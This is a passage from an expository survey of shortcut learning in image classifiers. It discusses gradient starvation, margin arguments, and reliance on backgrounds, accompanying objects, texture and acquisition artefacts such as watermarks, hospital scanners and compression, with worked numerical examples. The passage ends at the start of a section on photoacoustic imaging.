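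Suppose that, in the original set of 2,000 photographs, the edge is visible in all 1,000 platform photographs and in none of the others. At the start, every score is 50%, so each platform photograph contributes 0.5 to the push towards using the edge, for a total of 500. Now suppose the network learns the watch first and gives 95% to photographs with it and 5% to those without. The 950 platform photographs with the watch now contribute 0.05 each and the 50 without it contribute 0.95 each, for a total of 95. Learning the watch has removed about four fifths of the push to learn the edge. If the watch appeared in all 1,000 platform photographs and their scores rose to 99%, the total would be only 10.

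*Gradient Starvation* defines this formally. One feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified model of a very wide network with two features of unequal strength. In an example with points on a plane, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates when no straight line could separate the two classes. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them, and the network learned the straight line and ignored one coordinate. Longer training, a different optimisation method and several standard techniques against overfitting did not restore the curved boundary.

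Starvation is weaker when there are exceptions. The 50 platforms without the watch supply half of the remaining push of 95, and they keep contributing to it until the network classifies them correctly. Later work found that many networks learn the core features but give them too little weight, so the starvation is often partial. This leaves the question of why the exceptions don't correct the network.

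### Fitting the exceptions

A network can get an exception right by learning the edge or by memorising details of that particular photograph. Puli and colleagues show that memorising can be the easier option, using a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Each example had 300 inputs. One was the label itself, which made it a perfect core feature. Another was a cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time, multiplied by ten, so a weight of 0.1 on it changed the score as much as a weight of 1 on the perfect feature. The other 298 were random noise.

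The classifier labelled all 1,000 training examples correctly, but scored under 40% on test data where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time. It had used the cue to classify most of the training examples and noise to classify the exceptions, and the noise in new examples was different. The classifier had fewer weights than training examples, although researchers often attribute such behaviour to networks having more. The result depends on the cue being much larger than the feature that perfectly predicts the label, and the accompanying proof requires exceptions to make up less than a tenth of the data.

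Small weights matter because of the *margin*. Suppose a positive score means "platform" and a negative score means "other". The margin of a training photograph is the size of its score, counted as negative if the answer is wrong. Once a linear classifier gets every training photograph right, further training keeps increasing the size of the scores, and the weights slowly approach the proportions of the *max-margin* classifier, which gives every training photograph a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights overall. Puli and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, this classifier depends more on the cue than on the perfect feature.

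Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, had reached a similar conclusion in a different way. If one number represents the core feature and always equals the label, the max-margin classifier ignores the cue, however strong the correlation. This does not hold for real images, because objects of one class vary. They found that the more images a classifier must separate by core features alone, the larger its weights have to be. Separating all 2,000 photographs by the look of the platform would therefore take larger weights than using the watch for 1,900 and the look of the platform only for the other 100.

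They derive limits on the weight *w* that the max-margin classifier gives the cue. Let *r* be the overall size of the weights needed to separate just the exceptions by core features, divided by the size needed to separate all the images that way. If the cue takes the values +1 and −1, then

1 − 2√*r* ≤ *w* ≤ 1/*r* − 1.

If *r* is 0.04, the weight on the cue is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then lowers the margin by at least 1.2, so a photograph with a margin of 1 falls to −0.2 or below and gets the wrong label. As exceptions become more common, *r* approaches 1 and the upper limit on the cue's weight approaches zero.

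A classifier can also remain dependent on the cue because training stops too early. In the first steps, all photographs have about the same loss, so the majority determines the direction of the updates and the cue gains weight. Later steps can undo this, but they become smaller as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that in simple tasks the cue's influence relative to the core features shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln *t*, where *t* is the training time. Halving that influence requires squaring the training time, for example from 1,000 steps to 1,000,000.

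To isolate this effect, the researchers made two copies of every image, one with the cue matching the label and one with the cue contradicting it. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the contradicting ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new images to separate, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the cue than those trained on the balanced set, both with handwritten digits and with small colour photographs.

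Researchers still dispute how much of shortcut learning these margin arguments explain. Puli and colleagues propose replacing the usual loss with one that encourages equal margins on all examples, and report less reliance on shortcuts in several image and language tasks. But Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that controlling the margin can leave the shortcut in place. They analyse a linear network trained on clusters of images, with a squared-error loss that does not push margins ever larger. The network learns the directions of the larger clusters faster, and these directions also keep more influence after training.

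In the simplest case, the clusters lie at right angles to one another, each at distance 1 from the origin. The final weight for a cluster is then *π*/(*v* + *π*), where *π* is the cluster's share of the data and *v* measures how much images vary within clusters. In the platform example, each large group makes up 47.5% of the data and each small group 2.5%. If *v* is 1, their weights are 0.32 and 0.024, so a large group has about 13 times the weight of a small one. If *v* is 0.001, the weights are 1.00 and 0.96, and the imbalance almost disappears.

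Hermann and colleagues proved that linear networks are not biased towards the more available feature, but their proof assumes very little variation within each class. Lim and colleagues consider that assumption risky because real images vary a great deal. They also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and found that the network learned the shortcut labels more easily than the true ones. However, they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so the close match between those labels and the predictions is not independent confirmation.

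### Differences between networks

The type of network affects how strongly it relies on the easier cue. Hermann and colleagues found that this reliance increased with more layers and with nonlinear units, which let a network learn more than weighted sums of its inputs. Nearly all practical image classifiers have multiple layers and nonlinear units.

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) compared three architectures on four collections of small images. They added a white 4 × 4 pixel patch to each training image, whose position indicated the class. All the networks were nearly perfect on test images with the patch and much worse without it. The drop was largest for vision transformers, which compare all parts of an image with one another, and smallest for convolutional networks. Fully connected networks, which link every pixel to every unit in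 the next layer, came in between. Higher learning rates and longer training increased reliance on the patch in all three.

The ranking may partly reflect the use of convolutional networks, which are poorly suited to using position as a cue. A watch can appear anywhere in a photograph and can be recognised by its appearance, so the result gives little reason to expect convolutional networks to ignore it. In the drawings that Scimeca and colleagues used, a convolutional network again had a less extreme preference than a transformer, but both still relied most on colour. Wang and colleagues also found that a vision transformer recognised 92% of container ships from a small set of frequencies selected using a ResNet-18. The choice of architecture seems to affect how strongly a network relies on a cue more than which cue it relies on.

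### Simplicity as an explanation for success

Many researchers think simplicity bias is the reason neural networks work at all. A large network can fit even randomly assigned labels, so countless rules would fit the 2,000 photographs but fail on new ones. If training found such rules as readily as simple ones, test scores would be poor. They are usually good, which a tendency towards simple rules would explain. It seems odd that the same tendency would also cause shortcuts.

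The two claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of new data. The watch rule is simple, and it generalises to new photographs from the same collection. Simplicity protects against memorising individual photographs. But the watch and the edge are both general patterns, and simplicity doesn't favour the one that belongs to the intended concept. Scimeca and colleagues resolve the apparent paradox in the same way. *Gradient Starvation* also suggests that ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting when the dominant feature stays reliable, but does damage when it doesn't.

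A preference for simple cues can reduce accuracy even without a distribution shift. In the experiment by Shah and colleagues with the 95% cue, the test data came from the same source as the training data, yet the networks scored five percentage points lower than they would have with the more complex features. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that this bias can also do harm in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, if one group of images is harder for the network to learn than another. For instance, if platforms were harder to learn at night than by day, a network could do worse on the night images even if the training set had equal numbers of both and no watches.

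## Backgrounds, accompanying objects and textures

Many documented spurious cues, like the watch, were part of the scene being photographed. In a platform photograph, the station roof and the sky are background, and the watch is an accompanying object. The platform's size and position in the frame can affect how much a network relies on everything around it. The grain of the concrete is a texture of the platform itself, so researchers disagree about whether relying on it is a fault.

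To find out whether a network relies on one of these cues, researchers edit photographs or collect unusual ones. A photograph of the object without the cue tests whether the network misses the object, and a photograph of the cue without the object tests whether the network reports the object anyway. Replacing the background tests for both errors, because it removes the original cue and the new background can suggest a different class.

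### Backgrounds

Wildlife researchers use fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes, so a network trained on these pictures sees the same rocks and bushes repeatedly. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, tested networks on new pictures from the training sites and on pictures from other sites. The networks made many more errors at the unfamiliar sites, which is a serious problem for anyone installing such a system somewhere new. The background may not be the only cause, because a new site also brings different light, distances and camera angles.

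*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives two typical background errors. A network answers "ox" when it sees only a green pasture, or "camel" when it sees a cow in the desert. The first error comes entirely from a misleading background. A missing cue may have contributed to the second, because the cow is not in its usual pasture.

*Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) separated objects from backgrounds by cutting up ImageNet photographs and recombining the parts. Networks trained only on backgrounds did better than chance, so backgrounds contain usable information about the class. The recombined images showed that networks trained on whole photographs use this information. These networks often misclassified an object they could otherwise recognise when it appeared on another class's background. The study also concluded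 that more accurate networks depend less on backgrounds.

*Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) tested for false triggers by using editing software to erase the labelled object from ImageNet photographs and fill the gap with plausible surroundings. ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network that classifies 85.9% of the unaltered photographs correctly, still often gave the original label to edited photographs from some classes, including snorkel, bobsled, gondola, volleyball and canoe. It seldom did so for other classes, mostly dog breeds.

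In this experiment, "background" means everything outside the box that annotators drew around the object. Erasing a volleyball can leave the players and the net in the picture, so the test doesn't distinguish a network that relies on scenery from one that relies on accompanying objects. In the platform example, a picture with the platform erased could still contain the watch.

### Small objects and objects in corners

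Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle and make it large. Fatima and colleagues found that objects in ImageNet fill about half the frame on average, and that most are near its centre. To measure the effect of this habit, they cut out each object along its bounding box, shrank it to one of three sizes and pasted it onto a background with the original object removed. They placed it either in the centre or in the top right corner, and used either its own background or one from another class.

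The table gives the percentage of images that two networks classified correctly. On unaltered photographs, ResNet-50 scored 80.2%.

| Network | Object's share of the image | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Other background, centre | Other background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 25% | 79.8 | 76.5 | 67.4 | 60.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 14% | 74.4 | 70.1 | 50.8 | 46.5 |
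| ConvNeXt-Base | 6% | 59.6 | 50.1 | 20.2 | 15.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 25% | 72.4 | 70.2 | 55.9 | 55.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 14% | 62.2 | 56.8 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 6% | 45.8 | 36.7 | 11.8 | 6.8 |

The object is the same size within each row, so the difference between its own background and another one shows how much the background matters. For ConvNeXt-Base with a centred object, that difference is 12 percentage points when the object fills a quarter of the image and 39 points when it fills a sixteenth. Moving the object to the corner has a much smaller effect than shrinking it.

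Some of this reliance on the surroundings could be sensible, because they deserve more weight when the object itself provides weaker evidence. Fatima and colleagues tested how much of the loss was avoidable by training the ResNet-50 further on a set with equal numbers of images for every combination of size, position and background. Its accuracy on the smallest objects, centred on another class's background, rose from 11.8% to 54.6%, and the gap between the two kinds of background fell from 34 points to 8. The gain equals about half of the images that the original network missed. Many of those small objects were therefore recognisable, but the network had not learned to recognise them at that size and in those surroundings.

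The same pattern appears weakly across ImageNet's classes. ConvNeXt-Base is more likely to identify a class after the object is removed if that class's objects are usually small or off-centre. Fatima and colleagues expected a weak correlation, since classes also differ in how hard their objects are to recognise.

Some backgrounds are much more misleading than others. In a second version of the test, the objects came from ten classes that ConvNeXt-Base seldom identifies from the background alone, nearly all of them dog breeds. The backgrounds came from classes that it often identifies that way, such as snorkel and bobsled. When a dog in the corner filled a quarter of the image, accuracy was 79.8% on the dog's own background and 17.0% on the misleading one. Losing the usual background should matter little for these breeds, so most of the drop probably comes from the new background triggering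 a wrong answer. However, some photographs contained objects with no box around them, which the editing software left in place, so a network that answers "canoe" may occasionally be responding to a real canoe.

These results complicate the conclusion that more accurate networks depend less on backgrounds. Fatima and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50, one trained plainly and the other with several standard image alterations, such as erasing patches or blending two pictures. The alterations raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 80.3%. For objects filling a quarter of the image in the corner, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 68.2% on the object's own background but fell from 46.6% to 36.4% on another background, so the gap grew from 18 points to 32. Hiera, a transformer with 84.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs, had the lowest accuracy of all the networks, 1.3%, on the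 smallest objects in the corner of another background. More accurate networks may still tend to depend less on backgrounds, but a better test score does not guarantee that a particular network does.

In the platform example, by contrast, the platform fills the frame and the watch is small. This should limit the network's reliance on the watch, just as making a shape smaller reduced reliance on it when Hermann and colleagues varied the sizes of their circle and square. The network would be more likely to miss a distant platform at the edge of a holiday photograph, because it would have little to use except the surroundings, including any watch in the foreground.

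### Accompanying objects

Many of ImageNet's photographs of chocolate sauce also show a silver spoon. Jackson, Bonner and colleagues (2020), in *Camera Bias in a Fine Grained Classification Task*, cite an earlier finding that a network trained on ImageNet recognised the sauce by the spoon. The earlier work used a technique that finds the smallest area of an image that must be covered to make a network answer wrongly. If covering the spoon is enough, the network misses sauce that is still visible, just as the platform classifier misses a platform when the watch is absent.

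The closest documented parallel to the platform case is *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, a 2020 study of objects with and without their usual companions. Even with the study's two simple corrections, classifiers were about 30 and 41 percentage points less accurate on objects alone than on objects with their companions. A failure on an object alone is a missing-cue failure if the companion's absence caused it. Some failures may have other causes, because each classifier's two scores come from different photographs, and an object on its own might also be smaller, partly hidden or of an unusual kind.

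Comparing the two classifiers helps to separate these explanations. The photographs were equally difficult for both, so the difference of about 10 points between their gaps must come from training. The remaining 30 points could reflect reliance on the companion, the difficulty of the photographs, or both. Editing the companion out of a photograph and comparing the scores would separate the two, but the network might react to traces of the editing.

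False triggers from accompanying objects are easier to count, because the network predicts an object that isn't there. Peychev and colleagues built a program to sort the ImageNet errors of 962 models by probable cause. They first discarded answers that were counted as wrong only because ImageNet gives each photograph a single label. If a picture labelled "ox" also shows a barn, "barn" is a correct answer. The program then checked the remaining errors for several explanations in a fixed order, starting with confusion between similar classes, such as two brass instruments, and ending with spurious correlation.

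To identify spurious correlations, the program used a list of 1,019 pairs of classes that appear together in photographs more than once. If a network predicted one class of a pair when the photograph contained only the other, the program attributed the error to their association. For example, a model predicted "ski" for a photograph of a person in a ski mask with the Alps behind and no skis.

For the best models, such errors made up as much as 15% of the remaining mistakes on manufactured objects, the second-largest category the program identified. This share grew as models became more accurate, because other kinds of mistakes fell faster. The share for animals and other organisms was smaller and stayed about the same as models improved.

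The 15% is a rough figure. The program doesn't count cases where a model misses an object because its companion is absent, which Peychev and colleagues exclude by definition. If platforms and watches were on its list of pairs, it would count a picture of a beach and a watch being labelled "platform", but not a platform without a watch being labelled "other". It also can't detect a cue that has no ImageNet class of its own, and when an error has two possible explanations, it records the less serious one. These limitations make the count too low. But no one edited the pictures to check whether the accompanying object caused the error, so the program may also count some errors that had other causes.

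A comparison with human judgement suggests that the program is poor at identifying individual cases of spurious correlation. A panel of experts had previously classified the mistakes of ViT-3B, a large transformer. Of the 378 errors compared, the program attributed 31 to spurious correlation and the panel 52, but they agreed on only 7. Picking 31 errors at random would have matched the panel on about 4. The two totals, 8% and 14% of the errors, are of the same order of magnitude. They support the claim that co-occurrence explains a noticeable minority of a strong model's mistakes, but they don't support ranking models that differ by a few percentage points.

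Missing companions are still the less well-measured part of the problem. Peychev and colleagues cite two 2022 studies, one by Singla and Feizi and one by Moayeri and colleagues, which found that accuracy drops severely for some ImageNet classes when the accompanying features are missing. Moayeri and colleagues focused on 15 classes with strong spurious cues. According to Fatima and colleagues, Moayeri's team attributed the reliance on these cues to the objects in those classes being small and off-centre, which agrees with the later experiments on size.

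### Texture against shape

Texture is the fine pattern of a surface, such as fur, bark or the grain of concrete. Under the definition used for the watch, texture is a core feature, because fur is part of a cat, whereas a watch is not part of a platform. A network that recognises cats by their fur is therefore using real evidence. But people don't rely mainly on fur. They can recognise a cat from its outline alone, and they don't mistake a fur coat for a cat.

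Relying on a core feature can cause both types of failure. Fresh snow hides a platform's concrete and the gravel between the rails, but leaves the raised edge and the long parallel lines visible. A network that relied on the concrete and gravel would miss the snowy platform and might label a gravel car park "platform". Relying on them would therefore be a shortcut for a classifier that has to work in winter.

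Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested what a network does when shape and texture conflict. They filled 40 object outlines with the surface texture of a different object and showed them to VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The network's top answer matched the shape for 5 of the 40. On average, it ranked the correct shape 209th among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A random ranking would average about 500th, so the outline had some influence, but rarely enough to determine the answer. Shape mattered more than texture for manufactured and rigid objects, but less for animals.

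One of these images was a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. If a network answers "golf ball", the texture has caused a false trigger, but the image also tests for a missing cue because the teapot has lost its normal surface. Plain silhouettes test only for the missing cue. An earlier paper, *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016), was more favourable to networks. It found that networks trained on natural photographs became sensitive to shape without being trained for it, and that they predicted human judgements of shape well. In its tests, networks classified about 40% of silhouettes correctly, according to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the group behind the teapot experiment.

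The two results are compatible if a network uses pieces of an outline but not their arrangement. Baker and colleagues tested this with silhouettes that networks had classified correctly. When they scrambled the parts of some silhouettes, which kept many of the local edges but destroyed the overall form, people's accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When they kept the overall form of other silhouettes but changed the small details of the contour, people had no difficulty, but the networks could no longer classify them. Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks had no access to global shape. That is a strong conclusion to apply to all networks, since the experiment used convolutional networks from 2018, but it does show that correct answers on silhouettes are poor evidence of human-like shape recognition.

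Later researchers have questioned how to score such tests. A common measure, texture bias, is the number of answers that match the texture as a share of all answers that match either the texture or the shape. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, published in 2026, five leading networks were tested with only an object's outer contour available as a shape cue. They named the shape in 35% of trials, the texture in 27% and neither in nearly 40%. Because the measure leaves out the trials in which they named neither, it gives a texture bias of 44%, which might suggest that the networks used shape and texture about equally.

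People in the same study identified the shape in 87% of trials and the texture in 56%. The same calculation would give them a texture bias of 39%, close to the networks' figure, although they recognised shapes about two and a half times as often as the networks did. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers told people whether to name the shape or the texture, so the human figures measure ability rather than preference. Still, people's accuracy on shape alone was higher than the networks' accuracy on shape and texture combined.

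*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) raises the same objection to setting shape against texture, since a model or a person can use both. Its alternative is a test with pairs of images that arrange the same parts, with the same local textures, into two different objects. A model gets credit only if it recognises both objects. A model that considers only the local textures has no basis for labelling the two images differently, so it can't succeed by preferring texture or by guessing from a familiar patch. The researchers used this test on 86 models, including convolutional networks and transformers.

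A larger comparison appeared in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested more than 200 networks of many designs against human volunteers, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). They altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, turning some into solid black silhouettes and others into patches of texture, such as fur, without an outline. They filled other pictures with many small copies of an object, which preserved its inner details but destroyed its usual outline.

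None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of results across all conditions. When only the silhouette could identify the object, people did better than every network. The study covers far more designs and training methods than the 2018 tests, so the weakness is not limited to one generation of convolutional networks. The networks' errors on silhouettes are missing-cue failures, because silhouettes remove texture and leave the outline intact. These errors don't show that the same networks would rely on texture in an ordinary photograph, where both cues are present and normally agree.

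Poor performance on silhouettes may also come less from a preference for texture than from difficulty in assembling a shape. Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, broke the outlines of objects into fragments and tested 50 people and over 1,000 models. People recognised the objects accurately even when few fragments remained, but most models scored barely above chance. Only models trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy. People also did better with fragments that had a direction, like short dashes, than with fragments that had none, and models that shared this tendency did better on the task. When the researchers trained models to join fragments into contours, the models also came to favour shape over texture.

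## Watermarks, scanners and other traces of how images were made

Even with the watch edited out of every training photograph, the classifier could miss ordinary platforms if the pictures in the two classes came from different sources. For example, a railway company's archive might have supplied 950 of the platform pictures and only 50 of the others, all saved at the same compression setting. That setting would then predict the label as well as the watch did, although nobody looking at the pictures would notice it.

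An *acquisition artefact* is a trace that taking, processing or collecting an image leaves in its pixels. It isn't part of the scene, so a person standing on the platform could not see it. Some artefacts, such as watermarks, are obvious in the finished picture. Others are too faint for people to notice but are still present in the pixel values a network receives.

Artefacts become spurious cues when the classes differ in where their images come from. A picture agency may supply many of the photographs of one animal and stamp its name on them. A hospital with unusually ill patients may have its own type of scanner, so the scanner's noise is correlated with the illness. Test images and extra training images from the same sources contain the same correlations.

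### The source tag on the horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers have long used to compare classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures carry a source tag, a small copyright notice near the edge, which is distinctive of that class. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two classifiers trained on the collection, a neural network and one that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both classifiers did very well on the test set.

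The researchers made attribution maps, which mark the pixels that an explanation method credits for a classifier's answer. The maps highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but the lower left corner, where the tag was, for the Fisher vector classifier. When the researchers cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score fell greatly, while the neural network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". Its reliance on the tag therefore caused both missed horses and false detections.

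Unlike the watch, the tag was absent from most pictures of its class, so a rule based on the tag alone would miss four fifths of the horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the attribution maps and found that the classifier used the horse and rider in some pictures, hurdles and other riding equipment in others, and the tag in the rest. They expect it to fail on horses outside the collection. That prediction may be too sweeping, since the classifier must have recognised many untagged horses to do well on the test set, but a classifier that relies on hurdles will also have trouble with a horse in a field.

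The neural network accepted only square pictures, so a program padded the edges of rectangular ones. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had looked through attribution maps for all 20 classes without noticing this, and found it only through the clustering. Because the training software added the padding, even a careful check of the original photographs would have missed it. Watermarks also occur in other collections, as *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* found with ImageNet's pictures of cartons.

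### The pneumonia classifier and the hospitals

Hospitals differ in their equipment and patients, which makes medical images especially prone to spurious correlations. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked pneumonia in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

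The study measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on X-rays from both the NIH and Mount Sinai reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The score of 0.931 overstates how well the network recognised pneumonia, even inside the training hospitals, because comparing X-rays across hospitals raised it. The network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Networks trained on a single source had scored 0.802 and 0.750 on the same X-rays, so training on both brought no clear improvement in either place.

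A rule that ranks X-rays only by hospital, with Mount Sinai first, scores 0.861. The study's figures imply that about 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined test set came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from the NIH. If one X-ray is drawn at random from each group, the pneumonia case is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH in 74% of pairs, which the rule ranks correctly. In another 25%, both are from the same hospital, so their order is random and correct half the time, which brings the total to about 0.86.

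To use this rule, a network has to recognise the hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH X-rays and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because many other parts of the image also identified the hospital. When the researchers divided the images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty.

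Using images from only one hospital would not necessarily remove these traces either. Another network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 images. The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's files had black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went through the images by hand. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

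These results show that the hospital is easy to recognise, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test that, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two hospitals. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the proportion of those cases from each hospital differed.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, both training sources | AUC, Indiana |
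|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new X-rays from the same hospitals. It did not improve on X-rays from Indiana. Its scores there fell as the imbalance grew, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the uncertainty ranges overlap and the fall may be partly due to chance.

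This experiment also addresses a weakness in the original comparison. Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other sources used, and many of its patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department. Such differences could explain some of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815, but not the rise from 0.739 to 0.899 inside the training hospitals, because all five sets used patients from the same two hospitals and the same labelling methods.

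Testing at other hospitals does not always expose a spurious correlation. Zech and colleagues mention X-rays of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which often show the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it. A network that relies on the tube could miss the condition in a new patient who has no tube yet, much as the platform classifier misses platforms without the watch. Because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, this network might pass a test on another hospital's archive and still miss the patients who most need a diagnosis.

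### Recognising a dataset

A classifier can also sometimes identify which collection an ordinary photograph came from. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros called this task "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known collections and trained a simple classifier to identify each image's collection. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

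Some collections had more city streets and others more countryside. To reduce the effect of these differences, the researchers repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five collections. Accuracy was 61%, against 20% for guessing. But the cars also differed between collections. One collection favoured side views, for instance, and ImageNet had many racing cars. The test therefore detects any difference between collections, not only acquisition artefacts.

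Torralba and Efros also tested whether classifiers trained on one collection worked on the others. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with the object above pictures without it. Car classifiers averaged 53.4% on the collection they were trained on and 27.5% on the others. The size of the drop varied widely, from 96.9% to 26.7% for training on Caltech-101 but only from 35.2% to 32.6% for PASCAL VOC. Person classifiers trained on ImageNet did better on other collections than on ImageNet, mainly because two of the others were very easy. A collection can therefore be recognisable without its classifiers failing badly on other collections.

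Thirteen years later, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, using much larger collections gathered from the internet to be as varied as possible. A modern network had to decide whether an image came from YFCC, CC or DataComp. It was right on 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing. With six collections to choose from, it was still right on 69.2%.

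To test whether the network had memorised its training images, Liu and He ran a control in which the "collections" were random samples from one real collection. As they added images, the network quickly became unable to tell the samples apart, because there was no general pattern to learn. They also found that what the network had learned from naming collections was useful for recognising objects, which suggests that it relied at least partly on the content of the pictures.

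Collections seem to be harder to tell apart when their images come from the same source. Of the 20 possible sets of three collections, 16 gave accuracies above 80%. The other four all included both DataComp and LAION, which come from the same archive of web pages, Common Crawl. Even a network with about 7,000 weights scored 72.4% on the original three collections. Scimeca and colleagues measured how easy a cue is by the size of the network needed to learn it, and by that standard a collection's identity is an easy cue.

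Success at this game shows that images carry evidence of their origin, but not that a network trained for another purpose relies on that evidence, or that doing so would harm anyone. Knowing the collection would not help a classifier find platforms if developers drew platforms and other scenes from YFCC and CC in equal proportions. But if all the platforms came from YFCC and all the other scenes from CC, the classifier could get nearly every test image right by recognising the collection, and could be useless on photographs from other sources.

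### Cameras and compression

Many image programs build on a *visual encoder*, a trained network that turns each picture into a list of numbers supposed to capture what it shows. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 encoders and found that many also record how the picture was made. Using only an encoder's numbers, a simple classifier could often detect how strongly an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized. The traces were strongest in encoders trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP. With some of these, the classifier was more than 80% accurate at distinguishing six levels of JPEG compression, the standard method for shrinking photo files.

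Cameras left fainter traces. If owners of one brand photographed more birds, a classifier might guess the manufacturer from the subject, so Ramos and colleagues covered the central 95% of every photograph. This left too little for the encoders to recognise the content. A classifier using the numbers from any of the caption-trained encoders still identified the manufacturer more than 20% of the time, and more than 30% for some encoders, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine manufacturers.

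In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) then investigated why encoders keep this information. They argue that it helped during training because subjects and camera settings are correlated. In LAION, for instance, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. Photographers at a match stand far from the players, so the correlation exists in the world as well as in the dataset.

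To test the explanation, the researchers assigned each of 1,000 ImageNet classes one of 22 compression settings and recompressed the training pictures. In each class, a chosen share of the pictures received the class's setting and the rest received a random one. As that share rose, the networks became better at recognising compression settings, and also at recognising properties nobody had altered, such as the camera's manufacturer. As expected if the networks were using compression as a shortcut, they became less accurate on ordinary test images and more accurate on test images compressed in the same pattern as the training set.

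Weak correlations, however, caused no noticeable loss of accuracy. In the original ImageNet, the link between class and compression is only 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a share of about 5% in the experiment, so compression probably does little damage to a classifier trained on it. The danger is greater in a small, specialised collection where one archive supplies nearly all the images of a class, as in the railway company example.

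Stojnić and colleagues obtained similar results with camera settings. They trained encoders on three sets of 6.4 million LAION pictures, in which the link between camera settings and subject was weaker than normal, normal or stronger than normal. Encoders trained on the set with the strongest link were the most easily misled by a change of camera and the worst at recognising content.

### Two cases from scientific imaging

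Scientific instruments also leave traces in their images, and researchers often have only a few hundred images to train on. In photoacoustic imaging, laser pulses heat tissue very slightly and sensors record the ultrasound it gives off. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, studied four photoacoustic devices of the same model and found that each left its own marks on the images. For example, broken sensors caused streaks in one device's images, and some of another device's sensors responded slightly too early.

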